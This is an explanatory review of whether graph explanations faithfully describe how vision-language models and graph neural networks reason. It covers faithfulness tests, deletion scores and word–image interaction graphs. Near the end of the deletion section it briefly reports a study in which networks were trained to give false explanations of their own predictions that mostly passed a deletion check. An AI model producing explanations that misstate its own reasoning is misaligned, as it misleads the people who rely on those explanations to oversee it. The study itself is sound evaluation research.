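# Do graphs faithfully explain how multimodal AI models reason?

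## What does a graph explanation claim, and when is it faithful?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and produces either more text or a score for how well the two match. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, search image collections and, increasingly, help read medical scans. The output doesn't show how the network arrived at it, so researchers often add a graph explanation, which is a diagram of nodes and edges presented as the reason for the output. The diagram frequently comes with coloured regions marked on the image. Nodes can represent objects, words or pieces of the network's internal activity. Edges can represent relations in the scene ("left of", "holding") or the influence of one node on another.

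*A Survey on Interpretable Cross-modal Reasoning* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2023) collected fifteen systems of this sort. One explains an answer by the path boy → frisbee → 1948, which runs from the picture to a fact in an external knowledge base. Another draws coloured boxes around objects and puts the matching phrases of a sentence in the same colours. Readers can take in either at a glance, but the survey found no generally accepted criteria for judging such graphs and warned that their reliability "may be questionable". The path from boy to 1948 is sensible, but the network may have reached 1948 some other way.

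### From patches and words to an answer

Most current VLMs divide the image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and the text into word pieces, called tokens. A vision transformer processes the patches together, and an adapter converts the result into visual tokens that the language part of the model can process alongside the text. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) points out that each visual token keeps a link to one patch of the original image, which lets researchers highlight the image region that corresponds to activity inside the network. The model produces its answer one token at a time. At every layer, a mechanism called attention computes a weight for each earlier token, which sets how much that token contributes to the current one. Models such as CLIP, which only score how well an image and a text match, are simpler. They encode the image and the text separately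 as two lists of numbers and compare the directions in which the lists point.

Visual information can reach the answer by more than one route. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, ran a vision-language model on pairs of images that shared a question but had different right answers, then copied the internal states of the question's tokens from one run into the other. When the question asked where one object lay relative to another, the answer followed the copied states in 98% of cases with simple coloured shapes and 91% with natural images. When it asked what an object was, copying the states had no effect with coloured shapes and almost none with natural images. So for spatial relations, visual information moves first into the question's tokens and from there to the final token. A graph with an arrow straight from an image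 patch to the answer would misdescribe how the model handles a spatial question, even if it identified the right patch.

### Convincing people and being true of the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the distinction researchers still use between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake such an explanation for the model's actual grounds.

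*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a medical case in which the same thing happens with images. A model reads a chest X-ray and clinical notes and reports pneumonia. A heatmap marks the hazy parts of the lungs, and a highlight picks out the word "cough" in the notes. Clinicians associate both with pneumonia, so the explanation looks right. But "cough" also often appears alongside pneumonia labels in training data, so the model may have used the word and ignored the X-ray. A doctor cannot tell from the heatmap and the highlight whether it did.

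Asking the doctor whether the explanation seems right doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. People can only judge whether it resembles how they would have done the task themselves. Reference explanations written by people have the same problem, because they record what the model should have used, while a good explanation must also account correctly for the model's mistakes. This objection applies to some common scores for VLMs. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) note in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that measuring how well a highlighted region overlaps with a human-drawn box tests agreement with people, and can reward a method for finding conspicuous objects whether or not the model relied on them.

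An explanation can help people work better with a system without showing how the system reaches its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg give a hypothetical example in which a heatmap over a text highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the heatmaps that highlighted meaningful words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with how the model decided.

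*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging experiment in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It gathers studies in which heatmaps, methods that search for internal features, and methods that search for circuits all produced plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A reader who finds an explanation plausible has therefore learned little about what the network computes.

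A useful check must therefore be one that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this requirement independence. In practice, it means changing something and seeing how the model responds. For example, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) edited images to alter what VLMs had cited in their written explanations. Their paper, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, reports substantial gaps between what the models cited and what their answers depended on.

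None of these checks measures faithfulness directly, because nobody can observe a reasoning process and compare the explanation with it. Every test is a proxy that depends on its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Explanations lose information by simplifying, so a determined critic will find some input on which an explanation doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should stop looking for single counterexamples and ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. That seems right for graphs in particular, because some edges may be accurate while others play no part in the model's reasoning.

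### Where the graph comes from

Two diagrams can look the same on the page and have quite different ties to the model. It helps to sort them by origin.

Some models compute over a graph, usually a scene graph, which lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. In *Graphhopper* (2021), software extracts a scene graph from the picture, and a trained agent moves from node to node until it reaches an answer. Other systems use a graph neural network, which passes messages along the edges. Because the graph is part of the computation, it seems closely tied to the model, but the model may not rely on every part of it. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone still has to verify, and they recall that researchers had applied the label to attention before tests cast doubt on it.

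A model can also write a graph, as text, before or alongside its answer. The graph might list the relevant objects and show which ones bear on which others. *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs* (2026) uses such graphs to lay out the causally relevant attributes and assumptions in a scene, and reports that this structured guidance made the models' inferences more consistent. But the graph is itself an output of the model, and the answer may not have depended on it.

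Researchers can fit a graph from outside, without opening the network at all. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, hide random sets of patches and words, record the matching score each time, and look for the numbers that best reproduce those scores in the formula

score(M) ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

where M is the set of patches and words left visible, e₀ is a constant, eᵢ is the contribution of a single visible item, and eᵢⱼ is the extra contribution of two items that are visible together. The eᵢ become the weights of the nodes and the eᵢⱼ the weights of the edges, red for pairs that raise the score and blue for pairs that lower it. A graph like this summarises how the output responds to masking. It can do that accurately and still leave the inner workings open, since different computations can give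 the same pattern of responses.

Other graphs come from activity inside the network. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) treats the patches as nodes and draws an edge wherever the attention between two patches passes a threshold, which gives one graph per layer. A correlation graph joins units that tend to become active together. These graphs record something that happened in the model, but Agarwal points out that attention shows where signals go, not whether they affected the answer. Masking a region that receives heavy attention can leave the answer unchanged.

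The most ambitious graphs trace influence through internal features. A feature is a direction in the network's activity that responds to a recognisable pattern, such as a colour or a kind of object. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method for language models. It replaced parts of the network with transcoders, which are more readable components trained to copy what those parts do, and traced the computation through this replacement model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a VLM, Gemma-3-4B. The nodes of its attribution graphs are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. An edge's weight is the activity of its source multiplied by the strength of the source's connection to the target. The researchers then removed edges with negligible weight, and human experts worked out the final circuit from what remained. Even these graphs are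 therefore not a direct record of the original model's computation, because they are traced through a replacement model and people chose what to keep.

### Four claims about one red square

Two models are given an image of one red square to the left of a blue circle and asked, "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The first finds the circle and counts the red squares to its left. The second counts all the red squares and ignores the circle. Both answer "one". Someone then explains the answer with the diagram "red square, left of, blue circle" and draws a red box around the square and a blue box around the circle. The diagram correctly describes only the first model's reasoning, but nobody could tell this from the image, the answer or the diagram.

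This example comes from *GridVQA-X*, in which Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained one model to behave in each of these ways. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption fails on this one image, but it is more accurate over many images because the two models soon disagree. The table shows how both models, and a third, made-up one, respond to four changes to the image. The third model first looks for a blue circle, then counts all the red squares if it finds one and answers zero if it doesn't.

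| Image | Checks the relation | Counts red squares | Counts red squares if there is a blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square turned green | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle removed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Square moved to the right of the circle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second red square added to the right of the circle | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A person who offers the diagram as an explanation is making several claims. The simplest is that each node mattered to the answer. We can test this by changing the object a node represents and checking whether the answer changes. Changing the red square changes the answer for all three models. Changing the blue circle changes it for two of them but not for the model that only counts, so the diagram is wrong to include the blue circle for that model.

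Showing that two nodes influenced a model's answer does not show that the edge between them did. The third model needs both the square and the circle but never compares their positions. Removing either object would change its answer, which would make the edge look sound. Only moving the square to the other side of the circle, with both still in view, shows that "left of" played no part, because the answer stays the same. But if the circle is in the middle of the picture, this move would also change the answer of a model that only checks whether the square is in the left half. To detect that, one would have to shift both objects to the right together, until the square is in the right half. "Left of" is true of the picture whatever the model does, and it becomes a claim about the model only when someone presents it as a step in the computation.

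The coloured boxes present a region as the evidence. A box round the square is correct for every model in the table, but the model that checks the relation uses the square's position as well as its colour and shape, while the other two do not use its position. Telling these models apart requires changing one property inside the box at a time and leaving the surroundings alone. Blanking the whole box is less precise because it removes every property at once. Ky and colleagues show that deletion scores, which track how far the model's confidence falls as a region disappears, can even count against the right region when the text alone is enough for the answer.

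The last claim, usually left implicit, is that nothing important is missing. It is the hardest to check because it concerns everything outside the diagram. An obvious test is to blank out everything except the square and the circle and see whether the answer stays the same. The model that checks the relation would pass. Yet its answer of "one" also depended on there being no other red square to the left of the circle, and the diagram has no node for an empty patch. Belsare and colleagues treat the objects named in the question as the unique correct explanation, arguing that altering any other object cannot change the right answer. But it can, if the alteration creates another red square to the left of the circle. For counting questions, at least, the absence of other matching objects is part of the evidence, and a diagram of what is present will tend to omit it.

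Backup paths inside the network are also easy to miss. The transplant experiments had shown that the model uses the direct path from the image to the final token to recognise objects. But when Salazar and colleagues cut that path, the model switched to the path through the question's words and maintained its performance, so the cut alone could make the direct path look unimportant. A diagram showing only the direct path would be faithful to the ordinary run, but a reader couldn't use it to predict what happens when that path is cut.

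## What does deleting nodes, edges or regions prove?

The most common way to test a graph explanation is to remove part of the input and see how the output changes. Removing only the explanation tests whether it was necessary, and keeping only the explanation tests whether it was sufficient. Most of what researchers know about the weaknesses of this test comes from graph neural networks (GNNs) that classify molecules and artificial graphs, not from vision-language models (VLMs). These GNNs take the edges as actual inputs, and researchers often know which part of the graph determines the correct label, so they can more easily tell when the test gives a wrong result.

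### Two scores and two curves

Suppose a GNN receives a graph with twenty edges and gives its chosen class a probability of 0.90. An explanation marks four of the edges. Without those four the probability falls to 0.40, and with only those four it is 0.85. The two standard scores, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, define them, are averages over many graphs of these differences:

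Fid+ = full graph − graph without the explanation = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

Fid− = full graph − explanation alone = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

A good explanation should have a high Fid+ and a Fid− close to zero. Some researchers count changed predictions instead of changes in probability. With a cut-off at 0.5, the fall to 0.40 counts as a changed prediction, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 does not. Papers also use the names differently. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) uses "fidelity+" for sufficiency, and *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) swaps the two labels. Anyone comparing tables therefore has to check which part the researchers removed.

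For images, researchers usually remove a little at a time and plot the result. *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes such a test on a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using a heatmap that ranks the pixels. The deletion curve shows how probable the model's original response remains after researchers remove the top-ranked 5%, 15% and 30% of pixels. The insertion curve shows how probable that response becomes as they add the same pixels to a blank image. If the heatmap identified the pixels that mattered, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early. The area under each curve gives a single score.

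Researchers often deliberately delete only a small fraction of the image. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) explains that with larger deletions, the size of the hole and the artificial look of the filling start to dominate the score. Deleting material also does not always lower the output. When Baniecki and colleagues hid patches and words that their method marked as redundant, the matching score rose above its original value.

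### When the drop measures strangeness

MUTAG is a standard collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The accepted explanation for many of those that do is a nitro group (NO₂), which amounts to two edges. To compute Fid−, a researcher gives the network only those two edges, although it was trained on whole molecules. Zheng and colleagues point out that both scores assume the network still predicts sensibly on such fragments. If it doesn't, the output may change because the input is unlike the training data, regardless of how good the explanation is.

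Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) showed this happening in *GInX-Eval*. Inside their network, the fragments that make molecules toxic lay closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones, and the network classified them as non-toxic. Fid− would therefore have marked down correct explanations. The researchers also built a deliberately wrong explanation by reversing the known answer, so that the uninformative edges came first. Deleting those edges should not have changed accuracy, but accuracy fell. On graphs made from handwritten digits, this reversed explanation got the best faithfulness score of all.

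GInX-Eval fine-tunes the network on graphs with missing edges so that it adapts to the deletions before being tested. It removes the 10% of edges that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the network on the reduced training graphs and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs, then repeats this at 20%, 30% and so on. After fine-tuning, deleting uninformative edges no longer lowered accuracy, but deleting informative ones still did. Several well-known explanation methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, picked less informative edges than a random choice.

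However, fine-tuning changes what the test measures, because a fine-tuned network can learn to use edges that the original ignored. If accuracy holds up, the remaining edges contain enough information for the task, but the original network may still have relied on the deleted ones. On MUTAG, a network fine-tuned on graphs missing a random half of their edges still reached 85% accuracy. GInX-Eval is therefore better evidence of which edges contain useful information than of which edges the original network used.

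Robust fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed as an alternative in the same year, leaves the network unchanged and deletes fewer edges at a time. For necessity, it deletes each edge of the explanation with a probability of, say, 10%, and averages the change in output over many random draws. For sufficiency, it keeps the whole explanation and randomly deletes edges from the rest of the graph in the same way. To check the scores, the researchers took the parts of graphs that are known to determine the label, corrupted them by increasing amounts, and measured whether the scores worsened accordingly. A perfect necessity score would have a correlation of −1 with the amount of corruption. For one type of network on four datasets, ordinary Fid+ ranged from −0.92 to +0.23, while the robust version stayed between −0.99 and −1.00. In one of the eight combinations of network and dataset, though,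 both versions ranked the explanations in exactly the reverse order, possibly because the network had not learned that task well. The check also assumes that the networks use the part that determines the label. If a network has learned a shortcut instead, a strong correlation would be evidence against the score.

The same problem affects images. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of noise to heatmaps for an image classifier, so they knew which heatmaps should score worst. For Grad-CAM heatmaps on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, ordinary Fid+ tended to score the noisier ones higher, with a correlation of +0.81 where −1 would have been correct. The correlation was +0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for their new method, which fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on randomly masked images and never deletes more than that copy has seen deleted.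 Random masks avoid a flaw in retraining on each explanation method's own deletions, where the pattern of missing pixels can itself reveal the class, as when a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird. The score that keeps only the marked region visible ranked the heatmaps correctly under every evaluation method, so the weakness here was in the removal score. The new method only partly corrected it, and it tests the fine-tuned copy rather than the original classifier.

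### What "removing" an edge means

More recent work has examined how the deletion is done. For example, a node that averages messages of 6, 3 and 3 from three neighbours receives 4. If a researcher removes the edges from the two neighbours that send 3, the node averages over the one neighbour left and receives 6. If the researcher keeps those edges but sets their messages to zero, the node still divides by three and receives 2. Deleting the same two edges can therefore raise or lower the value, depending on the method.

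Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, tested how much the choice between the two kinds of removal matters. They ranked edges once with each kind, then scored both rankings under both kinds. For networks that add up their messages, the two removals are mathematically identical, and the experiments confirmed this. For networks that rescale messages by the number of neighbours or by attention, how the two rankings compared depended on the removal used for scoring in 10 of 11 combinations of network and dataset. In nine of those, each ranking scored better than the other under the removal that had produced it. An explanation method can therefore look better than its rival merely because it was designed and tested with the same kind of removal.

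The same applies to VLMs, because transformer attention also divides up a fixed total. Suppose three patches have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a researcher removes the first patch before the model computes the weights, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. If the researcher zeroes its contribution afterwards, they stay at 0.3 and 0.2. The first deletion corresponds to a picture without that patch and the second to a blocked signal in a picture that still contains it, so neither is the one correct way to delete it.

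Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *NICE* that zeroing also shrinks the overall size of the signals in a GNN. The gap from the original signals widens with each layer, even when the explanation is the known correct one. A fall in the output then reflects both the lost information and the smaller signals. Instead of zeroing a message, they replace it with random noise of the same size. This avoids the change in size, but the network may never have encountered a message pointing in a random direction during training.

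### Backup edges

Another problem would remain even with familiar inputs. The table gives the outputs of two made-up models that decide whether a man in a picture is cycling. Their input graph contains edge A, "man on bicycle", and edge B, "man holding handlebars". The first model needs only one of these edges to decide that he is cycling, and the second needs both.

| Edges present | Either is enough | Both are needed |
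|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B only | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first model, deleting either A or B alone changes nothing, so testing one edge at a time would give both a score of zero. Deleting both causes a drop of 0.50. On the intact picture, the model may have used A, used B, or added the two signals together up to a ceiling, and all three possibilities would produce the same numbers. Testing every combination of the two edges therefore shows that either edge can substitute for the other, but it can't show which of them the model used.

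*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), discussing earlier work by Faber and colleagues, also notes that a pattern can look unimportant when researchers remove it even though the prediction relied on it. Amara and colleagues warn that in larger graphs, accuracy can hold steady as the top edges are removed, then fall suddenly once the last of a correlated group is gone. VLMs also have backups, such as the second path that Salazar and colleagues found through the question's words. The question's wording can itself be the backup, and then no cut to the image will reveal what the model took from the wording.

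Researchers can delete edges in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. Twenty edges make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million subsets. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides a graph into clusters of connected nodes and deletes whole clusters. Its example is the nitro group, whose removal has a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects of its two edges. The paper calls this synergy, meaning that the edges work as a unit. The table suggests some caution about that reading, because edges that back each other up also produce a joint effect larger than the sum. Where both edges are needed, deleting either one causes a drop of 0.50 and deleting both causes the same drop, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

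Robust fidelity uses small deletions, which make it harder to detect edges that can substitute for each other. If each of two such edges has an independent 10% chance of being deleted, both disappear in only 1% of draws, and the average change for the pair is 0.005, compared with 0.50 when both are deleted together. It makes sense to report results at several deletion sizes, because small deletions miss redundant evidence while large ones risk creating strange inputs.

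### Size, filling and random controls

An explanation can also score well by being large. One that contains the whole graph gets a perfect result on both scores, because keeping it changes nothing and removing it leaves nothing of the graph. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their robust version doesn't fix this.

Deleting an explanation also doesn't reveal whether it contains irrelevant edges. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes nodes in a line and a network in which the first node receives messages only from its immediate neighbour. One explanation contains only the edge between those two nodes, and another contains every edge in the line. Removing either explanation cuts off the first node, so both get the same Fid+ score. In an experiment, enlarging the explanations from the top 30% to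 the top 90% of edges raised the robust version of Fid+ from 18 to 21 out of 100. The paper suggests deleting a fixed number of edges from an explanation, whatever its size. That version of the score fell from 54 to 34 for the same enlargement.

The graph of twenty edges from the beginning shows why that works. Suppose the network needs all four marked edges, and its score drops to 0.40 if any one is missing. Deleting any single edge from the explanation then lowers the score by 0.50. If someone pads the explanation with four idle edges, a single deletion hits an edge that matters only half the time, so the average drop is 0.25.

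The same graph shows why a score of 0.50 means little without a control. A random set of four of the twenty edges has a 62% chance of including at least one of the four that matter, so deleting random sets of this size lowers the output by 0.31 on average. The correct explanation beats chance by only 0.19. With sets of eight edges, the average random loss rises to 0.45, while deleting an explanation that includes all four edges that matter still lowers the output by 0.50, only 0.05 more. Keeping only the chosen edges separates the correct explanation from random sets much better in this case, because a random set of four would contain all the edges that matter only once in 4,845 draws on average.

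Every deletion score should therefore appear next to the scores of many random selections of equal size. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) includes such a comparison, and *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that on some datasets explanation methods struggle to beat randomly chosen edges. For image regions, the random selections should also match in shape, because an object can stay recognisable when scattered pixels are missing but not when a solid block is. A coloured box should be compared with boxes of the same size and shape elsewhere in the picture.

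Failing to beat a random-deletion control doesn't prove an explanation false. Amara and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, deleting random edges did about as much damage as deleting the known correct ones on all but one of the datasets where they could compare the two. They attributed this to correlations between edges and to random selections including a few correct edges by chance. If the evidence is spread widely, even a correct explanation can't do much better than a random one.

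Which regions look important also depends on what fills the missing parts of the image. *Saliency-R1* uses a blank canvas for insertion. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which tests VLMs in a similar way, starts from a blurred picture. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses noise computed separately for each image to keep the result closer to a natural one. For example, blacking out a black cat changes few pixel values and leaves its outline in place, so the cat may look unimportant, while a white cat in the same position would get a high score.

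The amount removed can also change which method looks better. In the noise-masking experiments, a simple baseline that covers one part of the image at a time did better at first, but the new method overtook it once about 20% of the pixels were masked. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* notes that comparing models is also difficult because their outputs can be on different scales, so a drop of 0.50 in one may not mean the same as a drop of 0.50 in another.

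Some researchers have responded by relying less on deletion. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) still reports fidelity but bases its main evaluation on explanations annotated by people, partly because fidelity can favour redundant explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies here too, since agreement with people shows what the model ought to have used, not what it did use. Deletion at least tests the model itself, so with good controls it seems preferable despite its flaws.

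### From molecules to photographs

The arithmetic of backups, padding and random controls applies beyond molecules, to any model whose input has separable parts. It is much less certain how badly strange inputs distort the scores of current VLMs. These models train on huge, varied collections of images, so a grey square may be less strange to them than two loose bonds are to a molecule classifier. However, the image results in *F-Fidelity* come from much smaller classifiers, and fine-tuning a large VLM again for every explanation method and deletion level would take a great deal of compute. Even for GNNs, Amara and colleagues don't recommend their procedure for routine use, because it takes so much compute.

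Deletion is best suited to showing that a node mattered. If removing an object lowers the output much more than removing matched random regions, and this holds for several ways of filling the gap, the output very probably depends on something about that object. A null result is weaker evidence, because a backup may have taken over. A good deletion score can also mislead. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to give false explanations of their own predictions, and on MUTAG the deletion score Fid+ rejected at most about 5% of them.

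Deleting an edge can test its effect only if the model takes that edge as input, as it might with a scene graph, and not if someone drew the edge over a picture afterwards. A chemist's graph contains the bond, so a researcher can delete it and leave both atoms in place. In a photograph of a square to the left of a circle, there is no separate "left of" to delete, and blanking out either shape removes an object together with all its relations. Even edges that are inputs may have little effect on the model's output. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Su, Duta and colleagues, 2024) studied networks whose edges can join more than two nodes. It found that on common real-world datasets, models that ignored the edges altogether were competitive, and that the explanations for individual nodes typically shrank to the node itself.

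Blanking a coloured region can show that something inside it mattered, but not which property.

A good score is most easily misread as proof that an explanation is complete. A Fid− near zero means only that the explanation is enough by itself to preserve the model's answer when everything else is removed. In the cycling example, edge A alone has a Fid− of zero, and so does edge B, even if the model added both signals together on the intact picture. Keeping only the explanation also can't reveal that an answer depended on something being absent, such as a second red square to the left of the circle, because a researcher has to add the square to find that out.

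## Do links between words and image regions show that the model combined them?

Some graphs have edges that join a word to a region of the image. These are easier to test than edges for relations such as "left of", which can't be deleted from a photograph. For example, an edge from "elephant" in a caption to the patches that show the elephant suggests that the model combined the two. Because both ends are inputs, researchers can hide either or both and check whether the pair has an effect that the word and the region don't have separately. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) points out that separate highlights on words and regions mainly show where a model attends, not whether a word and a region support each other or could replace each other.

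### Four runs of the model

The basic test runs the model with both inputs, with each input alone and with neither. If f is the model's confidence in its answer, the interaction is

f(both) − f(image only) − f(text only) + f(neither)

Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend. The last term adds back the starting level, which would otherwise be subtracted one time too many because both subtracted runs include it.

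Suppose the model's confidence is 0.2 with neither input, 0.3 with only the image, 0.4 with only the text and 0.9 with both. The image alone adds 0.1 and the text alone adds 0.2, so both together would give 0.5 if their effects added up. The interaction is the difference between 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. Researchers call a positive interaction synergy. If either input alone is enough to reach 0.9, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.7, because the inputs are redundant.

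*Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a photograph of lor mee, a noodle dish. A caption that names the dish repeats what the picture shows. Answering a question about what the dish is called and whether it is common in Singapore requires both the picture and the wording of the question.

| Case | Neither | Image only | Text only | Both | Interaction |
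|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger together | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Either is enough | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Only the text matters | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The text cancels the image | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

The third row is like the pneumonia model that relied on the word "cough" and ignored the X-ray. Separate highlights would mark both inputs, while an interaction graph would correctly have no edge between them. The last row has the same interaction as the redundant case, but for a different reason. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies the same four-term difference to models that control robots, treats a negative value as a sign of either redundancy or suppression. A reader needs the four separate numbers to tell which of the two a blue edge represents.

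The result also depends on the scale. Suppose the image and the text each triple the odds of an answer, whatever the other input contains. If the answer's probability starts at 0.10, either input alone raises it to 0.25, and both together raise it to 0.50. The interaction is 0.50 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.10 in probabilities, but zero in log odds. A weak edge may therefore come from the choice of scale.

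### From one pair to a graph

A real input contains many words and patches, and the interaction between two of them can change with whatever else is visible. Suppose a bird covers two patches. The word "bird" and the first patch might have an interaction of 0.4 when the second patch is hidden, and of zero when it is visible and already shows enough of the bird. The Shapley interaction index averages over all such contexts:

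Φ(i, j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δ(i, j, S)

Here n is the number of words and patches, S is a set of them that excludes i and j, |S| is its size, and Δ(i, j, S) is the four-run difference with everything in S visible throughout. Each set's weight is the probability of drawing it by first choosing a size, with every size equally likely, and then choosing a random set of that size. With only the word and the two patches, there are two contexts, each with a weight of one half, and the index is 0.2.

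Opposite interactions can cancel out when averaged. An interaction of 0.4 in one context and −0.4 in the other would give an index of zero, so a missing edge doesn't prove that the two inputs never interacted. Computing the index exactly also requires running the model on every possible subset of the inputs. An image of 196 patches with a caption of 30 tokens has more than 10⁶⁸ subsets, so researchers have to estimate the index from a sample.

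### How FIxLIP draws and tests its edges

Baniecki and colleagues' method, FIxLIP, fits a graph to a CLIP-type model's matching scores. They preferred to calculate the edges with the weighted Banzhaf interaction, a relative of the Shapley index in which each word or patch stays visible with the same probability p, independently of the others. Setting p to 0.7 keeps most of the picture and caption visible, which reduces the problem of strange inputs. It also makes the graph better at predicting the effects of light masking but worse for heavy masking. The edges therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of p.

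Masking images and captions independently saves a lot of computation because CLIP encodes them separately. A thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions need only two thousand encodings to produce a million scores. FIxLIP used about two million scores per explanation, and independent masking made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster.

The separate encoding also limits what an edge can mean. CLIP's score is, up to a constant, the dot product of two lists of numbers of unit length, one for the image and one for the text. If revealing a patch changes the image's list by Δu and revealing a word changes the text's list by Δv, the four-run difference is exactly Δu · Δv. A positive interaction therefore means that revealing the patch and revealing the word move the two encodings in similar directions. The model combines them only in the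 final comparison, so the word does not affect how the network processes the patch, although a line drawn between them could easily give that impression.

In the finished diagram, red edges show positive interactions and blue edges show negative ones. Stronger interactions have thicker, more opaque edges. One example shows an elephant and a small white bird. Red edges join "elephant" to every patch that contains the elephant, and other edges join "white" and "bird" to the single patch that contains the bird. The word "bird" itself has a blue box, because removing it might raise the score.

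FIxLIP can also combine the edges into a heatmap by adding p times the sum of each item's interactions to the item's own score. The colours depend on how researchers scale these scores. If they scale the image and the text separately, the strongest patch and the strongest word both get full colour, so the patch with the bird looks as important as the word "elephant". A shared scale shows that the word has the higher score. Anyone comparing a coloured word with a coloured region needs to know which scaling the researchers used.

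Baniecki and colleagues found that FIxLIP did better on insertion and deletion curves than methods that score each item separately. They also compared the graph's predictions with the model's actual scores for random masks. The rank correlation was only about 0.5 for rival methods and higher for FIxLIP, as expected, since FIxLIP is fitted to predict such scores. These tests used the 1,000 image–caption pairs that CLIP had matched most confidently, so the results may not carry over to poor matches.

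A third test used collages of up to four pictures, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, with a word for each. A good graph should link "banana" positively to the banana and negatively to the other pictures. Single-item Shapley values scored 0.70 with one object but only 0.37 with four, where random values score 0.25. FIxLIP with Shapley interactions scored 0.83 and 0.86. This is strong evidence that separate highlights can't match several words to several objects. But the test relies on CLIP itself linking each word to the right picture, so it partly measures agreement with people.

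XCLIP, another method, which draws edges only between words and patches, scored even higher on the collages, at 0.92 with four objects. But it did poorly on the insertion and deletion curves. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because it omits the individual effects of words and patches, as well as interactions within the image and within the text. So a graph can link the right words and patches and still predict the model's behaviour poorly.

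Edges that look wrong may be the most convincing evidence that the model combined a word with an image region. In one picture, the strongest interaction joined the word "doll" to a patch containing the printed word "dollar". CLIP had matched the caption to the picture correctly, partly because the two words are spelled alike. A person drawing a sensible explanation would not have included that edge, and a heatmap could have highlighted both the word and the patch without showing the link between them.

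### Choosing the nodes

An edge also depends on what counts as a node. CLIP-type models often split a word into several tokens. Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) applied FIxLIP to a medical model that splits "saddle embolus", a blood clot in the lung's main artery, into fragments such as "sad" and "dle" (*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*). The resulting edges were scattered and hard to read, so the researchers used a grammar parser to group tokens into phrases before fitting the graph.

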